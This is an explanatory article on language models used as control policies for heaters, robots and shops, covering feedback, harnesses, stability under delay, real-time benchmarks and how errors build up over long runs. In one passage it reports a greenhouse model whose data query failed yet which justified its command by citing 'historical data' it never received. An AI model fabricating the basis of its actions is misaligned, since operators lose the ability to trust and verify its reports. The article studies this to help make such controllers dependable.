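# Reliability of Language Models Used as Control Policies

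## How a language model becomes a controller

A language model acts as a control policy when it repeatedly receives the state of a system and chooses an action that affects the next state it receives. The system may be a building's heating, a robot arm, or the stock and prices of an online shop. Developers originally trained language models only to continue text, but engineers have since connected them to heaters, motors and company software. Such a controller is reliable if it keeps working over many hours when nobody checks each decision. Control engineering has had terms for this arrangement for decades, and the example of one heated room is enough to introduce most of them.

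### Feedback in a heated room

When an electric heater is used to keep a room at 21 °C, the room is the plant, the engineering term for the system under control. A thermometer supplies the observation, say 19 °C. The action is the heater's setting for the next minute, and the heater is the actuator, which turns a command into a physical effect. The 21 °C target is the set point, and the error is the gap between the set point and the measurement, here 2 degrees. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A basic thermostat has about the simplest policy, which is to heat below the set point and stop above it.

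An open window is a disturbance, meaning any influence on the plant or its measurements other than the controller's own actions. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois list doors, the weather and the number of people in the house among the disturbances that a domestic thermostat has to overcome. Sunlight falling on the thermometer is also a disturbance because it corrupts the measurement, even though it hardly changes the room's temperature.

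A heater on a timer would run for the same hours whether the window was open or shut. The thermostat responds, because cold air lowers the reading, the low reading switches on the heater, and the heater's warmth appears in later readings. This circular dependence is feedback, and an arrangement that has it is a closed loop. In symbols, one turn of the loop is

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), ε(t)), with a(t) = π(o(t)),

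where s is the state of the plant, o the observation, π the policy, a the action and ε the disturbance. Each action helps to produce the next observation. An open-loop test, which puts recorded situations to a model and scores its answers, leaves this dependence out.

Feedback lets a controller correct for things nobody foresaw, but FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the summary of a textbook chapter, warns that careless feedback can make a system unstable and pass sensor noise into it. It defines a loop as stable if bounded disturbances lead to bounded errors. Suppose a controller can both heat and cool a room, and each minute it corrects the temperature by k times the current error. The new error is then (1 − k) times the old one. With k = 0.5, an error of 2 degrees shrinks to 1 and then to 0.5. With k = 2.5, each correction is in the right direction but too large, so the error goes from 2 to −3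 to 4.5 and the room swings further and further from 21 °C.

### One cycle with a language model

Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, put language models in charge of a heater and fans in a small enclosure, with one decision every 60 seconds. Their design carries over to the room almost unchanged. One cycle runs like this:

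1. The thermometer reports 19.0 °C. Software writes the number into a prompt, along with the outside temperature and the set point. A standing instruction, the system prompt, comes before the numbers. In the enclosure experiment it explained what the heater and the fan do to the temperature and asked for smaller control values when the error is small.
2. The model generates an answer, one word fragment at a time. The required format was a short written reason followed by a heater value between 0 and 1 and a fan value of 0 or 1.
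3. A parser, which is an ordinary program, extracts the numbers. A validation step checks the plan, and if the plan is invalid, the software tells the model so and requests another.
4. The actuator carries out the command, for example 60% heater power for one minute.
5. The room warms to 19.3 °C, and the new measurement enters the next prompt.

Each test lasted about six hours, which makes some 360 decisions in a row.

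A check on format and range will catch a heater value of 1.7 or a missing bracket, but it will accept a command for full power in a room that is already too warm. The model's written reason offers limited protection because the heater responds only to the number. Østensen and colleagues found that their smallest models sometimes explained correctly that no action was necessary but then switched on the fan.

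A language model's actions also involve chance, unlike a thermostat's. Du and Chan (2026) emphasise in *Large Language Models in the Loop* that identical prompts can yield different outputs. The policy is therefore better described as a probability distribution over actions than as a fixed rule. A model that responds well to an open window today may respond differently tomorrow.

### The harness and the message history

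The harness is all the software in that cycle other than the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the external execution system around a model, which controls, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when the work may stop. A short script would be enough for the heated room. An agent that works for weeks needs a harness that also keeps notes, condenses old events and recovers from failed tool calls.

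The harness must also supply memory, because a language model on its own retains nothing from one call to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a "stateless text-completion engine". The harness usually provides continuity by including the message history, a transcript of earlier inputs and answers, in each new prompt. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that in Codex, the company's coding agent, this history includes previous messages and tool calls, so the prompt grows with the conversation, while the context window limits how much text the model can use in one call. A long-running harness therefore eventually has to drop or condense some of the history. If it drops the message in which the occupant asked for 18 °C at night, the model cannot recover the request.

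The history in the prompt also gives the feedback loop a second path. A wrong command at 10:00 can affect the model's next command at 10:01 both by making the room colder and by appearing in the prompt, whereas a thermostat responds only to the temperature.

The model and its harness are best treated as one controller and tested together, because a harness without a model issues no commands and the plant responds to what the two produce together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead calls the harness alone the controller and treats the model as a policy that the harness governs. Its formula is still useful. It writes the action as a draw from π(· | c(s)), where c is the function the harness uses to turn the full state s into the text the model receives.

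The harness can have a large effect. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. Six leading models in the standardised harness differed by only 4.9 points. These are leaderboard figures for long coding tasks, and a harness can make much less difference to a five-line heating prompt. For long-running agents, though, the model and harness are becoming harder to separate because developers now train frontier models with specific harnesses in the loop, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model and harness tested, and a vendor's update or a new rule for condensing the history creates an untested controller.

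### The same loop in a robot and a shop

None of these terms depends on temperature. The table applies them to three invented cases.

| | Heated room | Robot arm | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Air, walls and furniture | The arm and the objects around it | Stock, prices, cash and customers |
| Observation | Thermometer reading | Camera images, joint positions | Sales figures, emails, bank balance |
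| Action | Heater power for a minute | A small movement | An order, a price change, a reply |
| Goal | 21 °C | The cup on the shelf | A profit by the end of the quarter |
| Disturbance | An open window | Someone moves the cup | A late supplier, a dishonest customer |

The arm's policy may be a vision-language-action model, which extends a language model to take in images and instructions and output robot movements. The shop's agent acts through tool calls, and the harness passes each order or price to the relevant software. The agent's goal is stated in a sentence, whereas the goal for the room is a number. The agent's most important measurement arrives weeks after the actions it reflects.

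The plants also differ in how well they recover from a controller's mistakes on their own. An overheated room cools as heat leaks out through the walls, but a shop that has bought a thousand too many umbrellas keeps the excess until it finds buyers.

### What the alternatives guarantee

Most industrial plants already have a controller. Zhu, Zhao and Guo (2026), in *Towards Guaranteed Optimal PID Tuning for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, put the share of control loops that use PID control at more than 90%. The rule adds up three terms:

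u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫ e(s) ds + K_d de(t)/dt

Here u is the command, e is the error, and the three K values are gains, numbers that an engineer tunes for the plant. The proportional term responds to the present error. Used alone, it leaves a room slightly cold in winter, because holding 21 °C takes constant heat and the term produces no heat when the error is zero. The integral term accumulates past error, raising the heat until that shortfall disappears. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so the controller can reduce the heat before the room overshoots.

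Zhu and colleagues restate a theorem about PID control for a class of plants that may be nonlinear and only partly known. If the engineer has bounds on how strongly the plant reacts to its own state and to the command, and picks the gains from a region that those bounds define, the error goes to zero exponentially fast from any starting state and for any set point. The theorem doesn't apply to plants outside that class, such as one with a long delay, and badly chosen gains can make the controlled system oscillate or become unstable.

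At every step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to search for the best sequence of actions over, for example, the next hour. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and repeats the search. A limit such as "never above 24 °C" goes directly into the search. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) credits MPC with strong stability theory and built-in handling of constraints, though the guarantees depend on the plant model and on its designers' assumptions about uncertainty. Learned policies are typically neural networks that improve by trial and error, often in simulation. They run quickly and can work directly from camera images, but the paper reports that they have little stability theory, make constraints hard to enforce, and perform poorly in situations unlike their training.

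A general-purpose language model in the loop is also a learned policy, and most of its training had nothing to do with the plant. Du and Chan note that the model has no inherent stability properties and is far too slow for the fastest loops. They call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem of the field. Hybrids help somewhat. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the model proposes several plans, a simulator runs each one, and a cost function is used to select the lowest-scoring plan. The selection is only as good as the simulator, and it doesn't help if all the proposed plans are bad.

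### Why use a language model at all

Language models are attractive as controllers because they could take over work that a PID loop leaves to the engineer. Conventional control needs someone to model the plant, encode the objectives, tune the gains and validate the result. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) points out that ageing equipment, a new sensor or a new objective usually means repeating this work. A PID formula cannot take instructions in words, but in the paper's small greenhouse, one sentence in the prompt was enough to change the objective. The sentence made minimal fan use the first priority and accurate temperature the second. Fan use fell, and temperature control became somewhat less accurate.

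A conventional controller has no input for a maintenance log, a page of the heater's manual, or an email saying that forty people will be in the room at three. A language model can use all of these along with the temperature readings. The simplest language-model controller in the greenhouse, a prompt with no added tools, needed neither a model of the system being controlled nor hand-tuned gains.

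The engineering savings are easy to overstate. Someone still has to write the prompt, the parser and the checks, and the time saved by not setting up a PID loop before start-up may be spent later on testing. For one heater and one thermometer, there seems to be little reason to replace the thermostat. The case for a language model is stronger where goals change often or much of the relevant information exists only as text, as is usual in a shop and occasionally true in a building.

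### Capability and dependability

A controller is capable if it can do the task, and one good run is enough to show that. Dependability is a stricter standard. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. The original defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", with the stress on justification. The second, a working criterion, is that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. A dependable controller in a loop therefore does the task every time, keeps doing it under disturbance, and causes only bounded harm when it fails.

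The frequency and severity of failures need separate attention. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences, and a system can have one without the other. For example, a heater that doesn't work because of a blown fuse is safe but unreliable. If a heater holds 21 °C for three winters and then sets fire to the curtains, it was very reliable until the fire, but it was not safe.

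Someone also has to decide what "acceptable" means for the particular plant. A controller that makes the right choice 99 times in 100 would have an excellent score on most benchmarks, but at one decision a minute it would make about 14 wrong choices a day. Heating a well-insulated room wrongly for a minute barely changes its temperature, but a single wrong movement by a robot arm could injure someone next to it.

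Good performance under one condition is weak evidence of good performance under another. In the enclosure experiment, a Mistral model with seven billion parameters stayed within 1 °C of the set point on average. When the prompt asked it to prioritize saving heat, its average error rose to 6.5 °C. This was a small model, and the two strongest models in the same test coped with the change.

Rasheed and colleagues describe a failure in the greenhouse that capability tests would probably not have revealed. The prompt asked the model to consult records of an earlier MPC run before choosing a command to raise the temperature from 28.4 °C to 31 °C. The database query failed, but the model still returned a well-formed command, with the heater at 75% and the cooling fan on, and justified it by citing "historical data" that it had never received. Rasheed and colleagues observe that a quick look at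 the retrieved evidence exposes the failure, but in a loop that acts every minute, a person or another program has to check that evidence before the command reaches the heater.

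## Choosing what the model controls and how often it acts

In the greenhouse and enclosure experiments, the language model set the heater directly at each decision. In a less demanding role, it could tune a PID loop before start-up and take no further part, or use the calendar to adjust the set point while the PID loop ran the heater. The model's role determines how quickly it must answer and how much harm a wrong answer can do before something else corrects it.

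### Five roles, from loose to tight

Du and Chan sort published systems by how close the model is to the fast part of the control loop. Guarantees are weaker the closer the model is to the actuator. The table follows that order and uses a heated room as the example.

| Role | What the model does | What engineers can still guarantee | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing offline | Picks the gains of a PID loop before start-up | Whatever ordinary analysis proves about the finished controller | Decisions that can wait for a check |
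| Interpreting | Turns "forty people at three" into an expected heat load | Stability of the loop, but not the truth of the estimate | Plants whose logs and emails hold facts the sensors miss |
| Supervising | Moves the set point or limits every few minutes | Stability of the inner loop, within a tested range of settings | Changing goals on top of a controller that works |
| Planning | Orders the day's steps, such as pre-heating and airing | Each step's own controller, but not the sequence | Long tasks with many parts |
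| Acting directly | Sets the heater power every minute | Very little without a separate check on each action | Slow, forgiving plants, or tasks with no conventional controller |

Offline design is the safest role because people can inspect what the model produces. Du and Chan's example is LLM4PLC, in which a language model writes programs for factory controllers and a verifier checks them before they run. A failed check only delays the work. The finished controller contains no language model, so the plant isn't exposed to the model's randomness or slowness.

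When a language model interprets, supervises or plans, the guarantees don't cover whether its choices are right. A stable inner loop will hold a bedroom at 12 °C as reliably as at 21 °C if the supervisor sets the target to 12 °C. SayCan, a robot planner in the survey, partly addresses this by scoring each proposed step for whether the robot can perform it. This removes impossible steps, but a feasible step may still be the wrong one.

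Vision-language-action models and the greenhouse and enclosure controllers belong in the last row. Du and Chan think a language model should rarely act as the direct controller, and see such set-ups mainly as a way to test what models can do. They add that they prefer supervision because of what can currently be proved, and that this is not a permanent barrier. A direct controller may well perform better than a supervised one on some plants, but the case for using it has to rest on testing. In a building that already has a working thermostat, supervision seems the sensible default.

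### How well models design controllers

Offline design also allows a direct test of whether a language model adds anything, because a conventional method can attempt the same job. Shu, Chen and Li (2026) simulated four connected water tanks fed by two pumps in *Numbers Beat Words*. Each pump mostly affects the water level that an engineer would normally assign to the other pump, and the task was to raise one level while lowering the other. The controller had two loops and four gains. Its score combined tracking error with a penalty for adjusting the pumps too much, so lower was better, and leaving the pumps alone scored 22.7.

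A standard local optimiser, which improves a guess in small steps, started from ten sets of gains that gave both loops similar strength. It failed all ten times, with an average cost of 28.0, worse than no control. A language model with 14 billion parameters then received a description of how each pump moves each level, a hint that one loop should dominate, and 18 rounds of feedback. It proposed lopsided gains with a cost of 16.9. When the optimiser started from the model's proposals and refined the numbers, it succeeded all ten times and reduced the cost to about 12.0.

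Follow-up tests weaken this evidence for the model. The prompt had included a sample answer to show the required format, and that sample gave one loop a gain of 200 and the other a gain of 8. Shu and colleagues replaced these with equal gains and removed the hint. In five new runs, the model never came near the lopsided structure, and its average cost fell to 13.9. The original sample had therefore supplied much of the structure and steered the model towards a worse solution than it could find without that sample.

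The optimiser with naive starts was also a weak baseline. Virtual reference feedback tuning, a decades-old method that fits the gains to one recorded experiment, succeeded ten times out of ten after the same refinement, with a cost of 11.1. The engineer has to choose one number for this method. The language model's choice was acceptable in 8 of 10 cases, while using the median of some measured response times was acceptable in all 10. On a simple plant with one loop, a classical tuning rule beat the model outright. The model's best remaining case is a simulated plant with three coupled loops, where the model and optimiser together needed about 294 trial runs and a global search needed about 2,400. Shu and colleagues did not run the classical method on that plant, so the model's advantage may not hold against it.

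*Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader benchmark, CoDyControlBench, with 132 simulated systems that have one to six independently moving parts. Some of the systems are nonlinear or change over time. Six models each designed a PID controller and a sliding mode controller, which engineers derive from the system's equations, for every system. Models had three attempts with feedback in between, and the best attempt counted. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.8% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 90.4% and GLM-5.2 in 82.3%. Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5 succeeded in between 50% and 58%.

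More moving parts made the task harder for most models, although GPT-5.5's success rate stayed above 88% throughout. PID controllers were harder to design than sliding mode controllers, with average success rates of 63.0% and 80.6% respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because sliding mode gives the model a formula to fill in, whereas the model has to find PID gains by trial and error. Controllers designed by Qwen3.5, the weakest model, mostly failed by being too cautious. On the larger systems, only 0.2% of them diverged, but 68.3% settled too far from the target.

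The pass mark was lenient. A controller passed if its output stayed within 2% of the target during the last second and never overshot by more than 100%, so a part meant to move to position 5 could reach 10 on the way. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a feasibility screen, not a safety verification. A 5% failure rate is still quite acceptable at the design stage, because the engineer sees the bad simulation and discards the design, but a model that acts directly has no such stage in which to catch failures.

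### The model as an unreliable network link

When the model stays in the control loop, its faults affect the loop's behaviour. Du and Chan point out that control engineers have met most of these faults before, in systems whose sensors and controllers communicate over a poor network. In their formulation, the model occasionally chooses settings θ, and a fast controller computes the command u(t) = κ(x(t); θ) from the current state x(t). The controller keeps using the last θ until a new one arrives.

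Latency then acts like a network delay, since the model bases its settings on old readings. A failed or timed-out call resembles a lost packet, and the controller keeps the previous value. Keeping a set point of 21 °C is harmless, but keeping the heater at full power can be dangerous. Text output works like quantisation, the rounding of a signal to a limited set of values, because a model that writes "20.5" or "21" offers nothing in between. Unlike a failed call, a plausible wrong number reaches the controller, which accepts it and acts on it, so Du and Chan treat it as a disturbance.

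The benefit of this translation is that each fault comes with existing mathematics. For wrong answers the relevant property is input-to-state stability. A loop has it if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |d| so far),

where x is the distance from the target and d is the disturbance. The β term fades with time and the γ term grows with the size of the disturbance. In words, the loop forgets where it started and ends up no further from the target than the disturbances can push it. Du and Chan's stability template says that if the loop has this property under ideal settings, and if the model's errors are bounded, then the loop with the model in it stays near its target. The width of the band depends on the error bound and on the time between calls.

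The heated room shows how this works. Let x be the gap between the actual and the ideal temperature, and let δ be the model's error in choosing the set point. A controller that closes a fraction g of the remaining gap at each step gives

x(k+1) = (1 − g)·x(k) + g·δ(k).

If g = 0.5 and the set point is never more than 1 degree wrong, the room ends up at most 1 degree from the ideal, whatever the sequence of errors.

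Du and Chan call their result "a design template, not a theorem". The template needs a uniform bound on the model's error, and they know of no method that yields one. They assume only that large errors are improbable, and they allow for a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. For example, a supervisor might be half a degree out on most days and then output 70 because it used Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Its average error would still be small, but that one error would break the bound. The engineer can't judge this risk from the model's own confidence either, because, as the survey acknowledges, models can be confident when they are wrong.

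Errors also do more harm when they are correlated across calls. Suppose the set-point errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. If they are independent, the controller with g = 0.5 partly averages them out, and the room's error has a standard deviation of only 0.58 degrees. But if the model misreads the same note in every prompt, the error repeats and the room's temperature ends up off by the full amount. A true worst-case bound already covers this because it assumes the largest error at every step, but the probability of error in a single call does not account for correlation.

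The template also suits some settings better than others. An error in the set point adds to the disturbance, but an error in a gain changes the loop itself. If a supervisor raises the gain from 0.5 to 2.5, the unstable value in the earlier example, the loop can no longer correct the model's other mistakes. Du and Chan list whether a system stays stable when a model changes its operating mode among the questions that the field has largely left unanalysed.

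A practical way to bound the error is to have ordinary software restrict the set points the model can choose. If the software accepts only values between 18 and 23 °C, and the ideal value lies in that range, the error cannot exceed 5 degrees whatever the model outputs. Safety filters apply the same idea to individual actions. These limits keep the room habitable, but the temperature may still be wrong all day.

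### How a late action destabilises a loop

Delay can ruin a loop even when every answer is sensible. Take again the controller that corrects a fixed multiple g of the error x it has just measured:

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k).

With g = 1.2, each correction is slightly too large, so an error of 2 becomes −0.4 and then 0.08. The loop settles for any g between 0 and 2.

Now let the model take one full step to answer, so that each action uses the previous measurement:

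x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−1).

If the error has been 2 for two steps, the same gain of 1.2 now produces errors of −0.4, −2.8, −2.3, 1.0, 3.8, 2.6, −2.0 and −5.1. At the second step the room is slightly too cold, but the controller is still cooling it in response to the old reading of 2 degrees too warm.

The limit on g comes from solutions of the form x(k) = z^k, which must satisfy z² − z + g = 0. The roots multiply to g, and for g above 1/4 they are a complex pair of equal size, so each has size √g. The swings therefore die out if g is below 1, continue forever if it is exactly 1, and grow if it is above 1. At g = 1.2, they grow by nearly 10% per step. The one-step delay has halved the range of usable gains.

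Longer delays lower the limit on g further, so a slower controller must make gentler corrections. With a delay of d steps, the limit is g < 2·sin(π/(4d + 2)), which gives 0.62 for two steps, 0.45 for three and 0.15 for ten.

### A rule for matching speeds

The result is simpler in clock time. Let τ be the total delay and T the correction time, which is how long the controller would take to remove about two-thirds of an error if there were no delay. For a plant that simply accumulates what the controller puts in, which is roughly how a well-insulated room behaves over a few minutes, the loop is stable only if τ is less than 1.57 T. To avoid overshoot, τ has to be below about 0.37 T. Rounding for safety, the correction time should be at least three times the total delay.

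The total delay runs from the measurement to the moment the action takes effect. It includes the model's response time, time spent in queues, retries after an invalid answer and the plant's dead time, such as the minutes a radiator needs to warm up. Holding each command until the next decision adds half the decision interval on average. The engineer should calculate the total with a slow model response time rather than a typical one.

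Gentle control can let errors grow, so a second check is how far the plant can drift before the controller responds. The first response to a disturbance may take up to one decision interval plus the delay. That time multiplied by the plant's fastest drift must fit comfortably within the permitted error. Suppose an open window cools a room by 0.1 °C a minute. With a decision every 60 seconds and a 10-second delay, the room loses about 0.12 °C before the controller reacts, which hardly matters. A part on a conveyor moving at 0.2 metres per second travels 2 metres during the 10-second delay alone. Changing the gain can't fix that, so the system needs either a faster version of the model or a less time-critical role for it.

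Role and latency also affect each other, as Kara, Mate and colleagues found in *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*. They used open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters to manage two simulated networks, one of wireless sensors and one under attack by malware. Hand-written rules took about 2 milliseconds per decision. A model that did only the analysis and planning in an existing feedback loop took 1 to 9 seconds, and an agent that ran the whole loop through tool calls took 11 to 45 seconds. By the rule above, a 45-second delay calls for a correction time of more than two minutes, which both networks could tolerate.

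The extra seconds the agent took had mixed results. On the sensor network, the better agent lost 6.5% of data packets, compared with 11.4% under the expert rules, but used about 12% more energy. On the malware task, software checks rejected 90% of the actions the model proposed as an agent, compared with 43.5% of those the same model proposed inside the fixed loop. A rejected action, like a lost packet, never takes effect, so the agent was slower and also failed to act more often. Larger models might do better on both counts.

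### Tests against a running clock

Most benchmarks pause the environment while the model thinks, which hides the effects of its delay. Several groups have recently tested models without that pause. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 frontier models 50 games and web tasks, such as steering a snake or winning an auction before it closed. In the live condition, where the task kept running during each response, the best model succeeded on 44% of tasks, and no model completed more than 36% of them in all three attempts.

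Much of this was due to time. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the clock paused while the model responded, but only 14% when the clock kept running. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%. Slow servers explain part of the drop. To remove the effect of server speed, Tang and colleagues also ran a clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens the model generated. Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks on that clock and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 34%, so faster servers alone would not have closed the gap.

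More reasoning improved the results of all six models in this comparison when the clock was paused, but could worsen them when the clock was live. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 42% to 58% on the paused clock but fell from 16% to 8% on the live one. In one board game with a 10-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit but kept rechecking coordinates and answered after 12.5 seconds. Speed was not enough either, as Jev, which picks from set options in under a second, completed only 8% of tasks in all three attempts.

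The tasks were hard for people too. Human participants succeeded on 72% of the games but only 7.3% of the web tasks, where the best model reached 52.2%. Models did better than people when a task depended on reading detailed instructions, but worse when it depended on quick reactions. This is consistent with a division of labour in which a language model supervises and a faster system acts.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, found that the ranking of two models can reverse when a game keeps running while they respond. GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat Jev in five of six games when the games paused. When the games kept running, it scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51. Even an answer in under a second can come too late. In one game of Snake, the model chose a left turn that was safe when it observed the game, but its answer took 824 milliseconds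 and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The snake had moved one square further before the turn took effect, and the turn killed it.

These scores depend on the pace of the games as much as on the models. A 19-second response is too slow for Snake but adequate for a room that needs one decision a minute. The scores therefore don't carry over to other plants, but the method of including the model's real delay in the test does. *System1-Arena* (2026) likewise feeds each model's measured latency into its test environments, and *VLALagBench* (2026) links a robot's success to the age of its observations and the time it spends idle.

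One option is to use a slow model and a fast one together. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that reply quickly with agents that plan at length, in games that continued while the agents reasoned. The paper's combined system, AgileThinker, outperformed both kinds as the tasks became harder and the time pressure rose.

Pan and colleagues took the slow model out of the live loop. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried other moves in paused copies of the game and wrote short instructions for Jev to follow. Two rounds of this raised Jev's score from 13.51 to 24.19 and cost about $24 in model fees. The improvement depended on these trials. A single round of instructions written from the failures alone left the score at 13.08. The slow model was in effect back in the design role, where its 19-second delay no longer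 mattered. But the method needs a plant that can return to a saved state and try again, which few plants outside a simulator can do.

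## Estimating how errors build up over a long run

A language model that chooses correctly 99 times in 100 will almost always fail on long runs if a single wrong step ruins the run. The same error rate may cause only slight discomfort if the controller and the plant recover within a few minutes. An estimate for a long run therefore needs both the rate at which errors arise and the rate at which they are corrected, along with some evidence on whether either rate changes during the run.

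### When a single error ends the run

The simplest calculation assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that steps are independent, and that nothing repairs a mistake. An unbroken run of t steps then has probability p^t. The horizon at success level s is the number of steps after which that probability has fallen to s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive it by solving p^t = s:

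H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 69 steps | about 1 step |
| 0.999 | about 693 steps | about 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | about 6,931 steps | about 100 steps |

At one decision a minute, a model with an accuracy of 0.999 per decision has a 50% chance of running for eleven and a half hours without a mistake. For a 99% chance, the run can last only ten minutes. The 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon in every row, because the ratio, ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), doesn't depend on the accuracy p. The 99% horizon is the relevant one for someone who leaves a controller alone overnight, because they need to know when failure stops being rare, not when it becomes as likely as success.

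The chance of a failed run is roughly the number of steps times the error rate per step, as long as the result is small. The six-hour tests in the heated enclosure had about 360 decisions each. To get all of them right in 99% of runs, a model could make only about one error in 36,000 decisions. A model with 99% accuracy would complete less than 3% of such runs without an error.

Sinha and colleagues draw the encouraging conclusion from the same formula that the length of run a model can complete can grow rapidly even when benchmark scores seem to be levelling off. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy barely changes a benchmark score, but it multiplies the horizon by ten. The 99% horizon grows by the same factor as the 50% horizon, though it starts much shorter.

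### When errors can be corrected

A heating controller rarely needs 360 correct decisions in a row. A better model for it has two states, on track and in error. At each step, a controller that is on track goes wrong with probability a, and one that is in error gets back on track with probability b. If e(t) is the chance of being in error at step t, then

e(t+1) = (1 − b)·e(t) + a·(1 − e(t)).

In the long run e stops changing, which requires b·e = a·(1 − e), so the share of time in error is a/(a + b). With a = 0.01 and b = 0.2, that is 0.01/0.21, or 4.8%. At one decision a minute, the controller spends about 69 minutes a day in error, in about 14 episodes averaging five minutes each. The p^t formula gives the same controller less than a one-in-a-million chance of a day without errors. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on what five minutes of error does to the plant.

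Errors in this model also don't accumulate. The gap between e(t) and its long-run value is multiplied by 1 − a − b, here 0.79, at every step, so about 90% of the gap is gone after ten steps. After that, e(t) changes little, and errors are no worse in the sixth hour than in the second.

Either halving a or doubling b reduces the time in error to 2.4%. Halving a makes errors half as frequent, while doubling b makes each error half as long but leaves the frequency about the same. Shorter errors improve safety little where the first wrong action causes the harm.

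The recovery rate depends on the plant as well as the controller. It also combines two delays, the time to notice an error and the time to undo it. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors and self-recovery in language-model agents, traces both in a flight search. At step 3, instead of the departure field, the agent selected the browser's address bar, and at step 4 it typed the airport code into it. It recognised the problem at step 5 and was back on the airline's page at step 8. An average of five steps from error to recovery would correspond to b = 0.2, although one trace can't establish a rate. A supervisor who stepped in at step 5 would have saved at most three steps.

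A single value of b hides errors that go unnoticed. The greenhouse model's invented "historical data" are an example, because its later inputs would not necessarily have exposed them. Suppose 99% of errors last five minutes and 1% are permanent. With a = 0.01, a permanent error occurs about once in 10,000 decisions, or roughly once a week at one decision a minute. A one-day trial would probably miss it and give a misleadingly low estimate of 4.8% of time spent in error.

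### When a model should check its own work

One way to raise b is to have the model review its own answers, but a review can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, describe this with the same two-state model. Their error correction rate, ECR, is the chance that a round of review fixes a wrong answer. Their error introduction rate, EIR, is the chance that it spoils a right one. If a share Acc of the answers is correct before the review, the share afterwards is

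Acc′ = Acc·(1 − EIR) + (1 − Acc)·ECR.

The review helps only if Acc′ is larger than Acc. Subtracting Acc from both sides leaves (1 − Acc)·ECR > Acc·EIR, or

ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc).

The condition gets stricter as the model improves, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. At 95% accuracy, the ratio of ECR to EIR has to exceed 19, so a model that fixes 10% of its wrong answers can spoil at most about 0.5% of its right ones. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 0.1%. Repeating the review moves accuracy towards ECR/(ECR + EIR), which may be lower than the starting accuracy.

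Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of commonsense questions. Self-correction avoided lowering accuracy only in models with an EIR below about 0.5%. It raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6 points, and left o4-mini's unchanged. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. When a prompt told GPT-4o-mini to verify first, its EIR fell from 2% to zero, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points instead of falling by 6.2. However, it fixed hardly any more wrong answers than it had without the prompt, and Liu and Meng suspect that real gains require changes in training.

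Experiments in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also showed that models could not reliably recognise their own correct answers. Over several rounds of revision, they changed more answers from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi et al., 2024) surveyed earlier studies and found that self-correction works well where reliable feedback comes from outside the model.

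A controller in a loop gets feedback with every measurement, so results on mathematics problems probably understate how well it can recover from errors. Thermometer readings will show that a heater was left on full power, but not that the model has forgotten a request for 18 °C at night, because the room will stay at the wrong temperature and the readings will match the model's mistaken target.

### When mistakes lead to unfamiliar states

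So far a and b have been fixed numbers, but the error rate of a policy that learned by copying an expert depends on the situation it is in, and its mistakes lead it into situations where the rate is higher. This matters most for robots and vehicles, since developers train many vision-language-action models on recorded demonstrations. For example, a skilled driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do with two wheels on the verge, which is where a small steering mistake puts the imitator.

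Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let the imitator choose wrongly with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, let a run have T steps, and let each bad step cost at most 1. Their bound on the extra cost over the whole run is ε·T². A simplified argument shows where the square comes from. A mistake at step t can spoil all the steps that remain, and a mistake is equally likely at each step, so the expected damage is at most

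ε·(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ε·T²/2.

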